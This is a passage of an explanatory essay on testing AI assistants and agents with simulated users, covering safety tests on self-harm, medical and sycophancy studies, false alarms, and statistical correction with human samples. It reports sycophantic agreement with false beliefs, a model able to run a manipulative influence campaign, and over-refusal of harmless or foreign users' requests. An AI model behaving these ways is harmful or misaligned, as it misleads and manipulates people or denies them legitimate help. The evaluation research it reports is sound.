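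OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports similar tests with "realistic, yet adversarial user simulations". In conversations about self-harm, 91.3 percent of the assistant's messages complied with OpenAI's policies. This figure isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 60 percent, because OpenAI counts messages and Anthropic counts whole conversations. If every conversation had ten replies, each with an independent 91.3 percent chance of complying, about 40 percent of conversations (0.913¹⁰) would be free of violations. If the violations were concentrated in a few conversations, that share could be as high as 91 percent.

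Neither of these tests is described as simulating children. Claude.ai is for adults only, and the examples in Anthropic's child-safety tests are requests that could help someone abuse a child. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests for users under 18, on subjects such as eating disorders and age-restricted goods, but these use difficult examples derived from real use.

The cards differ in how much they say about the users:

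| Test | Who is simulated | Languages named | Human check of realism reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, long conversations | Personas written by policy experts | None | No |
| Anthropic, behavioural audit | Users in some of about 2,100 scenarios, most of them handwritten | Mostly English | No, and the card lists realism as a possible blind spot |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Instant | Adversarial users, with no personas described | None | No |
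| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, under 18 | Nobody, as the examples derive from real use | None | Not applicable |

In the behavioural audit, another model invents situations and plays the user to search broadly for unwanted behaviour by the assistant, such as encouraging a user's delusions. Anthropic warns that the audit gives too little weight to problems that occur mainly in languages other than English. Anthropic's single-message tests do cover seven languages, including Arabic and Hindi but not Swahili or Yoruba.

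The companies may have checked more than they published. But Anthropic is more cautious about simulated people elsewhere in the same card. It tested whether a version of the model without the usual safety training could run a manipulative social media campaign, and the model scored high enough to suggest a serious risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated. The same doubt applies when a model does well at supporting a simulated person in distress.

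Live use provides another check. OpenAI noted in the system card for GPT-5.1 that its offline tests resemble a worst case, while live measurements can show how common a problem is. With GPT-5.5 Instant, the offline score for emotional reliance on the assistant fell from 99.5 to 96.3 percent, which wasn't a statistically significant change, and OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in live experiments. It planned to investigate why the offline and live results disagreed.

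Some published test suites compare simulated choices with real ones. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested how well nine models could predict 1,000 real users' answers to questions about sharing data with AI systems. The best model matched 40.4 percent of the answers, compared with a little over 20 percent for random guessing. People's stated attitudes to privacy were often not the best predictor of their choices, so a simulated user who is "concerned about privacy" may guard information that a real person with the same concern would share. The data were questionnaire answers, but the result is still a reason to doubt tests that use simulated users to check whether an assistant gets people to reveal too much.

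### Real and simulated patients

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), by Bean, Payne and colleagues, provides the clearest warning about safety tests. A revised version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. The researchers gave 1,298 people living in the United Kingdom medical scenarios written by doctors, and asked them which condition the person in the scenario might have and what to do about it, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in a control group, any source they liked.

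When given the scenarios directly, the three models on average named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2 percent. They did no better than the control group.

The models had the knowledge, but much of it didn't help participants because they often left out symptoms the model needed and didn't always adopt the right answer when the model suggested it.

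Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with simulated patients told to use everyday language, keep their messages short and not invent symptoms. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, which reproduced a little over half of the fall from 94.9 percent. A developer who relied on the simulation would have learned that conversations cause problems, but would have badly underestimated the size of those problems.

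All the participants lived in the UK, so the study can't show whether the gap is larger in India or Kenya, or for people who find it hard to describe symptoms in English. They also didn't have the condition described in their scenario. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), which also used online participants in simulated medical scenarios, points out that the low stakes may weaken emotional responses. Someone with real chest pain might explain it less clearly, or might know it much better than a participant knows a written scenario. The three models are old by now, and newer ones may ask better questions.

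Simulated patients may do too well because they know what is in their medical record. *Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator* (Liao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) describes an early simulator built from hospital cases. The simulator sorts each message from the AI doctor into one of ten categories, looks up the relevant facts and replies by a rule, such as asking the doctor to be more specific when a question is too vague. Few real patients would recite the findings of an ear scan, down to which walls of the ear canal have thickened, or end by repeating the doctor's advice almost point by point, as the simulated patient does in one of the paper's examples.

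Newer simulators are designed to hide some of this knowledge. In *ResidencyRL* (2026), a system for training medical agents, Gemini 3.5 Flash plays the patient and reveals background details only when the agent asks about them. A patient with low health literacy might say "the little white heart pill" instead of "atenolol 50 mg". This tests whether the agent can work out which drug the patient means, but not what happens if the patient misunderstands the answer and takes the wrong pill.

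*From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) describes a patient simulator as part of the measurement instrument, because its replies determine what evidence the interviewer can get and how hard it is to get. The paper also warns against counting each conversation as a different patient. It cites a study whose 60 conversations were variations on two written scenarios. If neither scenario includes a patient who is afraid to mention a symptom, generating more conversations from them won't add one.

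### Objecting when the assistant is wrong

An assistant can also cause harm through sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, if it agrees with a false belief. To test for this, an evaluator can have a simulated user make a false claim and object when the assistant corrects it. A sycophantic assistant will give in. The test is realistic only if the simulated user objects when real people would.

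In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Xindi Huang took real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Huang had several models write the user's next message and compared their versions with the real one. Real users who replied objected after 20.5 percent of challenges and 8.2 percent of endorsements. GPT-6 Luna, the main simulator, objected after 27.1 percent of each.

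Luna's objections depended much more on whether the assistant seemed to be right:

| The assistant | Its position, as judged by a model | Real users who objected | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| disagrees with the user | correct | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| disagrees with the user | incorrect | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| agrees with the user | correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| agrees with the user | incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

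In one conversation, a real user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole because, to an outside observer, the fall takes forever, while the black hole evaporates in a finite time. The assistant partly agreed, and the user repeated the argument. Luna, simulating the same user, instead explained why the argument was wrong.

Huang concludes that a GPT-simulated user applies pressure mainly when the assistant is wrong, so the test measures fact-checking more than the ability to withstand disagreement. The table suggests that simulated users would distort some tests more than others. When the assistant correctly disagreed, Luna objected about as often as real people did. The largest error came when the assistant endorsed a false belief, which is the situation that matters most in a test of whether the assistant encourages delusions.

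Suppose an assistant endorses a false belief three times in a row, and users object to each endorsement at the rate in the last row. About 68 percent of real users would object to none of them (0.878³), compared with 7 percent of simulated users (0.419³). The simulated user would usually interrupt the harmful conversation by correcting the assistant, so the evaluator would not see where it might have led.

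This example probably exaggerates the problem for tests that explicitly tell the user model to hold a belief, because Luna was given only the earlier conversation. Most of the real users were also presumably just mistaken about something, which is very different from having a delusion.

Other simulators responded to disagreement more like people do, though they often objected too much. Claude Opus 5.5 objected after 43.4 percent of challenges and 23.6 percent of endorsements, compared with 21.2 and 9.4 percent for real users in the same smaller set of conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 was closer to real users, at 13.5 and 7.1 percent. An assistant could therefore seem more or less sycophantic depending on which of these models plays the user.

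The results are less certain because a model, GPT-6.1 Sol, also labelled which messages were objections, and no person labelled them using the study's own definitions. Two other models labelled smaller samples. One model's labels showed the same pattern, while the other's showed almost no difference between how Luna and people responded to disagreement. Luna also replied to about a fifth of challenges by saying that the assistant had misunderstood its request. If all of these replies count as objections, Luna responds to disagreement about as strongly as people do.

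The finding that Luna reacts to correctness is more secure, because it held under every definition of an objection that Huang tried. But a second model agreed only moderately about which positions were correct, and according to that model's labels, real users also objected more often when the assistant was wrong.

Huang tried to make Luna more realistic. Showing it real replies from similar situations didn't help. Telling it to use only the knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, made its overall response to disagreement about as strong as people's. But it still objected to about half of the challenges that were wrong, so it was still using knowledge the user hadn't shown.

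### When distress doesn't sound like distress

None of these studies compares how accurately models simulate vulnerable people from different language groups. There are measurements of related behaviour, but what they mean for safety is an inference:

| Way of communicating | What researchers have measured | What may follow for safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| Local expressions for distress | Apparently no comparison of simulated and real users | Simulated users may use only phrases the assistant already recognises |
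| Indirect requests | Simulated chatbot users explain more of their task in the first message than real ones do | They may also reveal danger too early |
| Deference to authority | Four of the five simulators that Huang tested objected more often than real users | Tests may miss people who quietly accept bad advice |
| Low literacy | Models playing schoolchildren do far better on reading tests than the children | Simulated patients may understand instructions that real ones would not |
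| Mixed languages | Models playing language learners switch languages far more often than the learners do | Tests may miss a message in which only the crucial word is in another language |

Shona speakers in Zimbabwe, for example, may describe depression or anxiety as *kufungisisa* ("thinking too much"). Someone who translates this into English might write, "I am thinking too much these days. I just want to rest." An assistant could respond with tips for better sleep. A user model told to play a depressed woman from Harare might instead write, "I've been feeling hopeless and depressed", and the assistant would recognise the problem at once. The evaluator would conclude that the assistant can help depressed people in Zimbabwe.

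This example is invented, and assistants may handle the phrase well. Models' training data describes many such expressions, so a careful evaluator could prompt the user model to use them. But earlier evidence on dialects suggests that the model might then use them far too often.

Deference is also less clear-cut than it appears in the table. A patient who would never contradict a doctor may contradict a chatbot. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* argues that the wish to be a "good patient" matters less with a language model. That wish may still influence people who see the assistant as an expert, but researchers would have to measure this separately for each group.

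### Missed harm and false alarms

Unrealistic simulated users can make an assistant look safer or more dangerous than it is. Those who state their problem clearly, cooperate and stay until the end make danger easier for the assistant to notice and respond to, so a test can overestimate its safety. This overestimate seems more likely for people whose distress is hard for the assistant to recognise. Adversarial users and caricatures can cause the opposite error by provoking failures that would be rare in real conversations.

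False alarms matter because developers act on them, and an assistant that learns to treat every ambiguous message as a crisis will refuse reasonable questions. Anthropic tests for this with harmless requests, such as questions about suicide prevention research, and with ambiguous ones, such as indirect expressions of distress. Fable 5.1 refused fewer than 1 in 200 harmless single messages about suicide and self-harm. The card doesn't report a separate rate of unnecessary refusals for long conversations on the subject.

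Most people who talk to an assistant are not in crisis, so a test with many simulated emergencies can understate what share of the assistant's alarms would be false in real use. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT users show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania in a given week, though it cautioned that such rare cases are hard to measure. Suppose an assistant recognises 95 percent of these people and wrongly suspects an emergency in 1 percent of everyone else. If half of the simulated users are in crisis, 99 percent of its alarms will be correct. Among a million real users, it would correctly identify 665 people and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only 6 percent of its alarms would be correct.

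Whether a false alarm is acceptable depends on how the assistant responds. Mentioning a helpline to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, but refusing to answer a question about medication could leave a person without information they need. If the assistant often mistakes a dialect or an unfamiliar expression for a sign of danger, people who speak that way will go without such information more often. Claude 3 Opus refused users more often when they were described as foreign and less educated.

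Grading can also produce false alarms. Anthropic deliberately grades its single-message tests strictly. Many of Fable 5.1's answers about illegal drugs discouraged drug use but still counted as harmful because they included practical details. Strict grading helps find possible problems, but someone who will take the drug anyway might be safer with those details. A simulated user can't show which answer would lead to less harm, because it doesn't act on the answer after the conversation.

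### The ethical case for simulation

An evaluator can't responsibly recruit people at risk of suicide to find out whether an untested assistant makes them worse. A single bad reply could hurt a participant, and the most useful tests are the ones most likely to produce bad replies. A bad reply to a simulated user hurts nobody, and the developer can repeat the conversation after changing the model. The case for simulating users is especially strong when the users are children, who can't consent on their own.

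Medical training has relied on similar reasoning for decades. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) explains that students practise with actors, and increasingly with language models, to avoid exposing real patients to unnecessary risk. The study compares simulated patients with actors because privacy rules often make real conversations hard to obtain, though it acknowledges that actors are an imperfect standard. Another drawback of using real conversations from people in distress is that they may never have expected anyone to read them.

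However, if an assistant is tested only with simulated users, vulnerable people will still encounter any dangerous behavior that the simulation missed. They will encounter it after release, probably without having agreed to an experiment and without a clinician watching. This risk is greatest for groups that the simulation represents badly. The ethical case therefore supports using simulated users first, and for the most dangerous situations, but it doesn't justify skipping every check with people.

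These checks don't have to put anyone in danger. Bean and colleagues found a serious problem by giving people written scenarios about illnesses they didn't have. *PSI-Bench* (2026) compares simulated patients with depression against a human reference, and its scores agreed well with the judgments of mental health professionals. Professionals who know how people in Harare or Lagos talk about distress could also review simulated conversations, so no one in crisis would have to take part.

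## How can evaluators combine simulated and human users?

Evaluators can hold most conversations with simulated users and use a smaller set of conversations with people to check and correct the results. The worse the user model predicts a group's behavior, the more human participants evaluators need from that group, and the less they save by using simulated users.

### Supplementing people or replacing them

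Zhou and colleagues, who replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench with 451 Americans, suggest first using simulated users to compare many agents. People would then do only a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard ones, and researchers would report whether the ranking of agents and the main conclusions stayed the same.

This plan would catch an agent that does well with simulated users and badly with most people, but a small human sample may include very few people from a minority group. Seshadri and colleagues therefore want evaluators to use several user models and to check the results against people from diverse groups "if possible". Recruiting these people is often hard, as they found with older AAVE speakers. Evaluators who can't recruit people from a group can avoid claiming that the agent works for that group.

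Anthis and colleagues are more optimistic in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025). They think the current weaknesses of simulated research participants can be solved, and that simulated participants are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for piloting studies, which gives a draft study to 50 simulated participants and examines the reasoning that the model writes before each answer. One draft survey asked how often people had encountered content made with AI. A simulated participant who knew little about AI reasoned that they probably couldn't recognise such content, and answered "rarely". The question didn't distinguish between how much AI content people see and how much they notice.

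A simulated participant can help a researcher find ambiguous questions even if it doesn't resemble any real person, because the researcher can check whether a question is ambiguous. The same method might reveal confusing instructions in a τ-bench task before 160 people attempt it.

*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew et al., 2024) argues that proposals to replace people with language models conflict with the values behind research with human participants, including representation and inclusion. More accurate simulated users wouldn't answer this objection. A customer in Nairobi can tell an evaluator that the test leaves out her main problem with online shops, while a simulated customer pursues whatever goal the evaluator wrote.

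Recruiting people doesn't fully answer the objection either, since someone who follows a script on Prolific has little influence over the agent. Participants would have more influence if evaluators asked them which tasks to test and what a good result would be. The objection is much weaker when evaluators run an agent 10,000 times to find software faults, because nobody would have asked people to do that.

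### When simulators agree with one another

An evaluator with no human data can't safely trust a result just because several user models agree on it, since the models may share the same error. If every model overestimates support for a policy by 15 points, for example, they will all give the same wrong figure. Zerhoudi used opinion surveys to test whether agreement can be trusted. Six language models answered 60 questions as randomly chosen people from 12 countries, including Kenya, Pakistan and the United States, and Zerhoudi compared the share of simulated people choosing each answer with the share of real people who chose it. Measured as variance, 58 percent of the error was common to all six models.

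About two thirds of this common error was the same in every country, so evaluators can correct for it. Zerhoudi measured the average error for each answer in seven countries and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five. This reduced the average error in those five from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points, still above the 10 points that Zerhoudi treats as acceptable. Subtracting the errors of unrelated questions instead raised the average error to 24.6 points. The correction doesn't improve comparisons between countries, because an error common to both already cancels out.

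For those comparisons, disagreement among the models is a useful warning. When Zerhoudi took one valid and one invalid comparison at random, the models disagreed more about the invalid one 87 percent of the time. Sending the most disputed fifth of comparisons to people lowered the share of invalid results among the rest from 63.7 to 54.8 percent. These percentages exclude comparisons for which it was unclear from the data whether the error was acceptable. Of all the comparisons left to the models, 24 percent were clearly valid, 25 percent clearly invalid, and 51 percent undecided. An evaluator could therefore use disagreement to decide which comparisons to check with people first, but not to approve the rest. Zerhoudi used existing survey answers, so nobody has yet tried the procedure on a new study.

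Surveys are only indirect evidence about conversations. In a conversation, one wrong message can change everything that follows, and the resulting error may differ between two agents instead of cancelling out. Zerhoudi says interactive tasks need separate evidence, and tested one set of conversations in which people decided whether to donate to charity. All the simulators exaggerated people's engagement by such similar amounts that Zerhoudi couldn't test whether disagreement between simulators warns of error.

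The four-country study gives a rough idea of how a correction might transfer between groups of customers. For young participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria, the simulated success rate was 5.5 points too high on average. Subtracting 5.5 points would reduce the error for young AAVE speakers from 9.0 to 3.5 points. For young SAE speakers, it would change the estimate from 0.8 points too high to 4.7 points too low. The samples are small, but an evaluator with no data on either group couldn't know whether the correction would reduce the error or increase it.

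### Correcting results with a human sample

A safer correction uses people from the group in question. Hullman and colleagues describe several ways to do this, of which the best known is prediction-powered inference. It starts from the human result and uses the simulation to remove some of the chance variation:

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{Y} - \lambda\left(\bar{f}_{\text{people}} - \bar{f}_{\text{all}}\right)$$

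Here $\bar{Y}$ is the agent's success rate with people, $\bar{f}_{\text{people}}$ is the simulated success rate on the tasks those people did, and $\bar{f}_{\text{all}}$ is the simulated rate on a much larger set of tasks. The weight $\lambda$ is larger when the simulation predicts people better.

Suppose 160 people each do one task, drawn at random from a large pool, and the agent succeeds with 44 percent of them. Simulated users succeed on 60 percent of the same tasks but on only 56 percent of the whole pool. The people apparently got slightly easy tasks. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the corrected estimate is

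$$44 - 0.5 \times (60 - 56) = 42 \text{ percent}$$

The simulation in this example is far too optimistic, but that doesn't change the correction, because an error of 15 points on every task would raise both simulated rates equally.

How much this helps depends on the correlation $\rho$ between simulated and human outcomes. With unlimited simulated conversations and the best weight, $n$ people are worth about

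$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

people without a simulation. At $\rho = 0.5$, 160 people count as 213, and at $\rho = 0.3$ they count as 176. Ten simulated conversations for each human one already give most of the benefit, or 207 instead of 213. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) puts the same rule another way: if the predictions explain a quarter of the variation in outcomes, the study needs about a quarter fewer people.

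Even an excellent simulator can't reduce the number of human users needed much further, because the outcome of a single conversation is partly luck. If the tasks' true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, and the simulator predicted each rate exactly, its predictions would still have a correlation of only 0.58 with individual human outcomes. Combining those predictions with results from 160 people would give the same precision as testing 240 people without a simulator. If the evaluator ran each simulated task only once, the correlation would be 0.33. Five runs per task would raise it to 0.49.

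A well-designed human study may not need this correction. If people do every task in the pool equally often, the two simulated rates in the formula are equal and the correction is zero, because the design has already removed chance differences in how easy people's tasks were. The simulation then helps only if it can also predict which people will succeed.

Combining simulated and human responses has so far produced modest gains. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 predicted decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data gave estimates as precise as those from at most 11,275 human decisions, which implies a correlation of about 0.35 between predicted and human decisions. In another project, on two social surveys, the gain was at most 14 percent.

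The savings would also be unequal. If $\rho$ were, hypothetically, 0.5 for SAE speakers and 0.3 for AAVE speakers, an evaluator would need about 194 AAVE speakers to match the precision of 160 SAE speakers. Under the formula, a lower correlation always means that more human users are needed for the same precision. Cutting every group's human sample by the same percentage to account for the simulation would therefore leave the least certain results for the people evaluators already know least about.

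Each group also needs its own correction, because errors that differ between groups distort comparisons even when the average error is small. Hullman and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's labels were 90 percent accurate, but an estimate based on them was off by roughly 30 percent. The estimate's 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

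The method assumes that the participants resemble the real customers. It removes the simulator's bias relative to the participants, so if they are all experienced Prolific workers, the corrected result still describes experienced Prolific workers. The sample-size formula also becomes unreliable below about 20 people, and *PRISM-X* had only 17 participants with intermediate or basic English. Researchers have yet to extend the formula to studies in which each person has several conversations. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have enough human data for a stable correction would be just as happy using those data alone, and many probably would if the correction gains them only 14 percent.

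### Why past validation isn't enough

Many researchers instead show that simulated and human results matched in one study, then use simulations alone in the next. Hullman and colleagues argue that this approach can't support a firm conclusion about people. Such a conclusion would require that the model hadn't seen the test material during training and that its errors didn't affect the quantity of interest. A researcher who could establish the second condition would have little need for the simulation. The first condition is also doubtful for τ-bench, whose tasks have been public since 2024.

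Simulated users that match people in one area may not match them in another. In the attempt to repeat 156 experiments with language models, the share of main effects they reproduced fell from 77 to 42 percent when the topic was socially sensitive, such as race or gender. Validating simulated users on ordinary shopping tasks would therefore be weak support for using them in a test about discrimination complaints.

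*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) examines the same problem for companies that compare two versions of a product. A company can use earlier human tests to learn how to predict human outcomes from simulated ones. For this to work on a new comparison, the relationship between simulated and human outcomes must stay the same, and the simulated outcome must capture everything about the new version that affects people.

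The non-native customers who wanted to exchange a kettle show how the second condition can fail. If a new agent confirms each request, these customers will do better, but simulated customers who were clear from the start will not. No conversion can recover this improvement from the simulated outcomes, because it doesn't appear in them.

Persson and colleagues tried their method on 417 headline tests from the website Upworthy, each comparing a question with a headline that wasn't one. Questions lowered real visitors' click rate by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini's predictions showed 39 percent of that effect, and the best conversion raised this to 68 percent. The remaining difference was small enough to be chance, but this doesn't show that the conversion removed the error.

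They conclude that a test with simulated users is correct "only by assumption", while a randomised test with people is correct by design. Past data can show that the assumption is false but can't confirm that it holds for something new. This is awkward for developers, who would most like to test new kinds of agents cheaply.

Persson and colleagues also offer a way to choose the size of a human pilot. An evaluator minimises

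$$\text{expected cost} = nc + N\ell \cdot P(n)$$

where $n$ is the number of people in the pilot, $c$ the cost of each, $N$ the number of eventual users, $\ell$ the loss per user from a wrong decision, and $P(n)$ the chance that the estimate is wrong by enough to matter. Suppose a shop has 100,000 customers, a wrong decision costs $1 per customer, and 400 human conversations at $5 each would lower the chance of a serious error from 15 to 10 percent. The pilot costs $2,000 and saves $5,000 on average.

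For a minority of 3,000 customers, the same calculation gives a saving of only $150, so the shop would not run a separate pilot for them. An evaluator who cares about unequal service has to either count a larger loss per person when a group is badly served or require a minimum amount of evidence for each group.

### How many conversations a study needs

The number of people depends on the question. For a difference of $d$ between two groups with success rates near $p$, a standard approximation is

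$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2} \text{ conversations per group}$$

This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The table assumes success rates near 50 percent, independent conversations, and enough simulated runs to make random variation in their results negligible.

| Question | Human conversations |
|---|---:|
| Does success differ by 10 points between two groups? | 400 per group |
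| Does success differ by 5 points between two groups? | 1,600 per group |
| Is the simulated rate wrong by 10 points for one group? | 200 |
| Is the simulation's error 10 points larger for one group than for another? | 400 per group |
| Is agent A's lead over agent B 10 points larger in one group than in another? | 800 per agent in each group |

Answering the last question requires 3,200 conversations in total. An evaluator who only wants to know whether switching agents would harm a minority can compare the two agents within that minority, which takes about 800.

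Conversations by the same person aren't independent. If each person does $m$ tasks and the correlation between that person's outcomes is $r$, the study needs $1 + (m-1)r$ times as many conversations as it would if they were independent. With four tasks each and $r = 0.2$, a study that would need 400 independent conversations per group needs 640, or 160 people per group. That is still far fewer than the 400 people needed if each did one task. Seshadri and colleagues had about 40 people in most of their groups.

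A study that finds no significant error hasn't shown that the simulation is accurate. Zerhoudi's approach is better: choose an acceptable error in advance, then check whether the confidence interval lies entirely inside that limit, entirely outside it, or across it. With a limit of 10 points, and allowing only for the number of human conversations, the four-country results look like this:

| Group | Simulated minus human | Approximate 95% interval | Verdict |
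|---|---:|---:|---|
| SAE, all ages | −0.6 | −5 to 4 | acceptable |
| AAVE, all ages | 10.6 | 6 to 15 | undecided |
| India, 18–34 | 3.8 | −4 to 12 | undecided |

The simulation almost certainly overestimates success for AAVE speakers, but the data are too limited to tell whether the overestimate exceeds 10 points. For India, the data are consistent with both no error and a fairly large one.

Small samples are still worth collecting. If a problem affects one in ten members of a group, a sample of 22 has a 90 percent chance of including at least one person who runs into it. An evaluator who reads those conversations can find the problem and fix it without knowing exactly how common it is. The evaluator could then add simulated users who trigger the same failure, to check that it doesn't return in later versions of the agent.

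### Finding participants

Crowd platforms can recruit people quickly where they have enough members. Elsewhere, participants can bring in people they know, as they did in Nigeria. But friends often have similar schooling and typing habits, so six friends provide less information than six strangers. Evaluators can reduce this overlap by starting with several people who don't know one another and limiting how many others each may invite. They should also record who invited whom, so that the analysis can account for these connections.

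Local partners, such as universities, community groups or libraries, can reach people who have never joined a research platform. But each partner skews the sample in its own way. A university in Lagos will mostly supply students, and an adult literacy class will supply people who find reading harder than most customers do. Recruiting through two or three very different partners at least shows whether the result depends on where the participants came from.

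Partners can also check the tasks. A task about a refund to a credit card may seem odd to someone who pays for everything by mobile phone, and their confusion would look like a failure of the agent. Hazra and colleagues warn that pilot participants from the same pool as the research team tend to share its blind spots. A partner should therefore see the draft tasks before the evaluator finalizes them.

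Screening questions need as much care as recruitment. Seshadri and colleagues left out Americans who mix Standard American English and African American Vernacular English. This makes the groups easier to compare, but a study meant to represent customers should include these speakers. It should also record participants' first language and English proficiency.

Real chat logs require no recruitment, and the people in them have their own goals. A company can sometimes link its logs to what users did next, as Chen did with purchases at the matchmaking service. But logs include only people who chose to use the chatbot. Customers who found it confusing may have switched to the telephone after one attempt, so the logs will contain fewer and fewer of the people the chatbot serves worst.

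Most logs also don't record the user's dialect or first language, and guessing these from the text would miss AAVE speakers who write to a shop in standard English. The users may not have agreed to research, which matters more when their messages mention health or money. A short optional survey after the conversation could ask for consent and language background, though people who had just given up would rarely answer it. Logs may be most useful for checking the human study. If real customers write much shorter messages than the participants did, the participants were probably trying harder than customers would.

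### What to report

Readers need enough detail to repeat the simulation. *Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording each simulated user's persona, task instructions, inputs, actions and stated reasons, along with the time, the exact model and its settings. The exact model matters because agents' scores can change a lot between versions, as they did in *Rufus-Air*.

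Ma and colleagues also have people and models do the same task, then ask why their behaviour differed. The model may have ignored its persona, the persona or instructions may have been vague, the person may have interpreted the role differently, or the difference may be due to chance. They treat a single such comparison as a way to find faults, not as statistical validation.

Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting users' behaviour, task outcomes and ratings separately. For claims about groups, evaluators should also report each group's human and simulated success rates, whether the simulated rate is too high or too low, and how uncertain that difference is. They should explain how they recruited participants and report how many dropped out. If they changed the simulator's prompt after seeing the human results, they need to test the change with new participants, because they may have fitted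 the prompt to chance patterns in those results.

Most of this fits in a short paragraph. An invented example:

> One user model (name, version and settings in the appendix) played the customers in 920 conversations. Prolific supplied 160 SAE speakers and 150 AAVE speakers in the United States, who did four tasks each. The simulated success rate was 2 percentage points too high for SAE speakers (95 percent interval −3 to 7) and 11 percentage points too high for AAVE speakers (6 to 16). No participant had learned English as a second language, so the results don't cover customers who did.

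The owner of a shop in Texas could see from the last sentence that the test left out many of the shop's customers.
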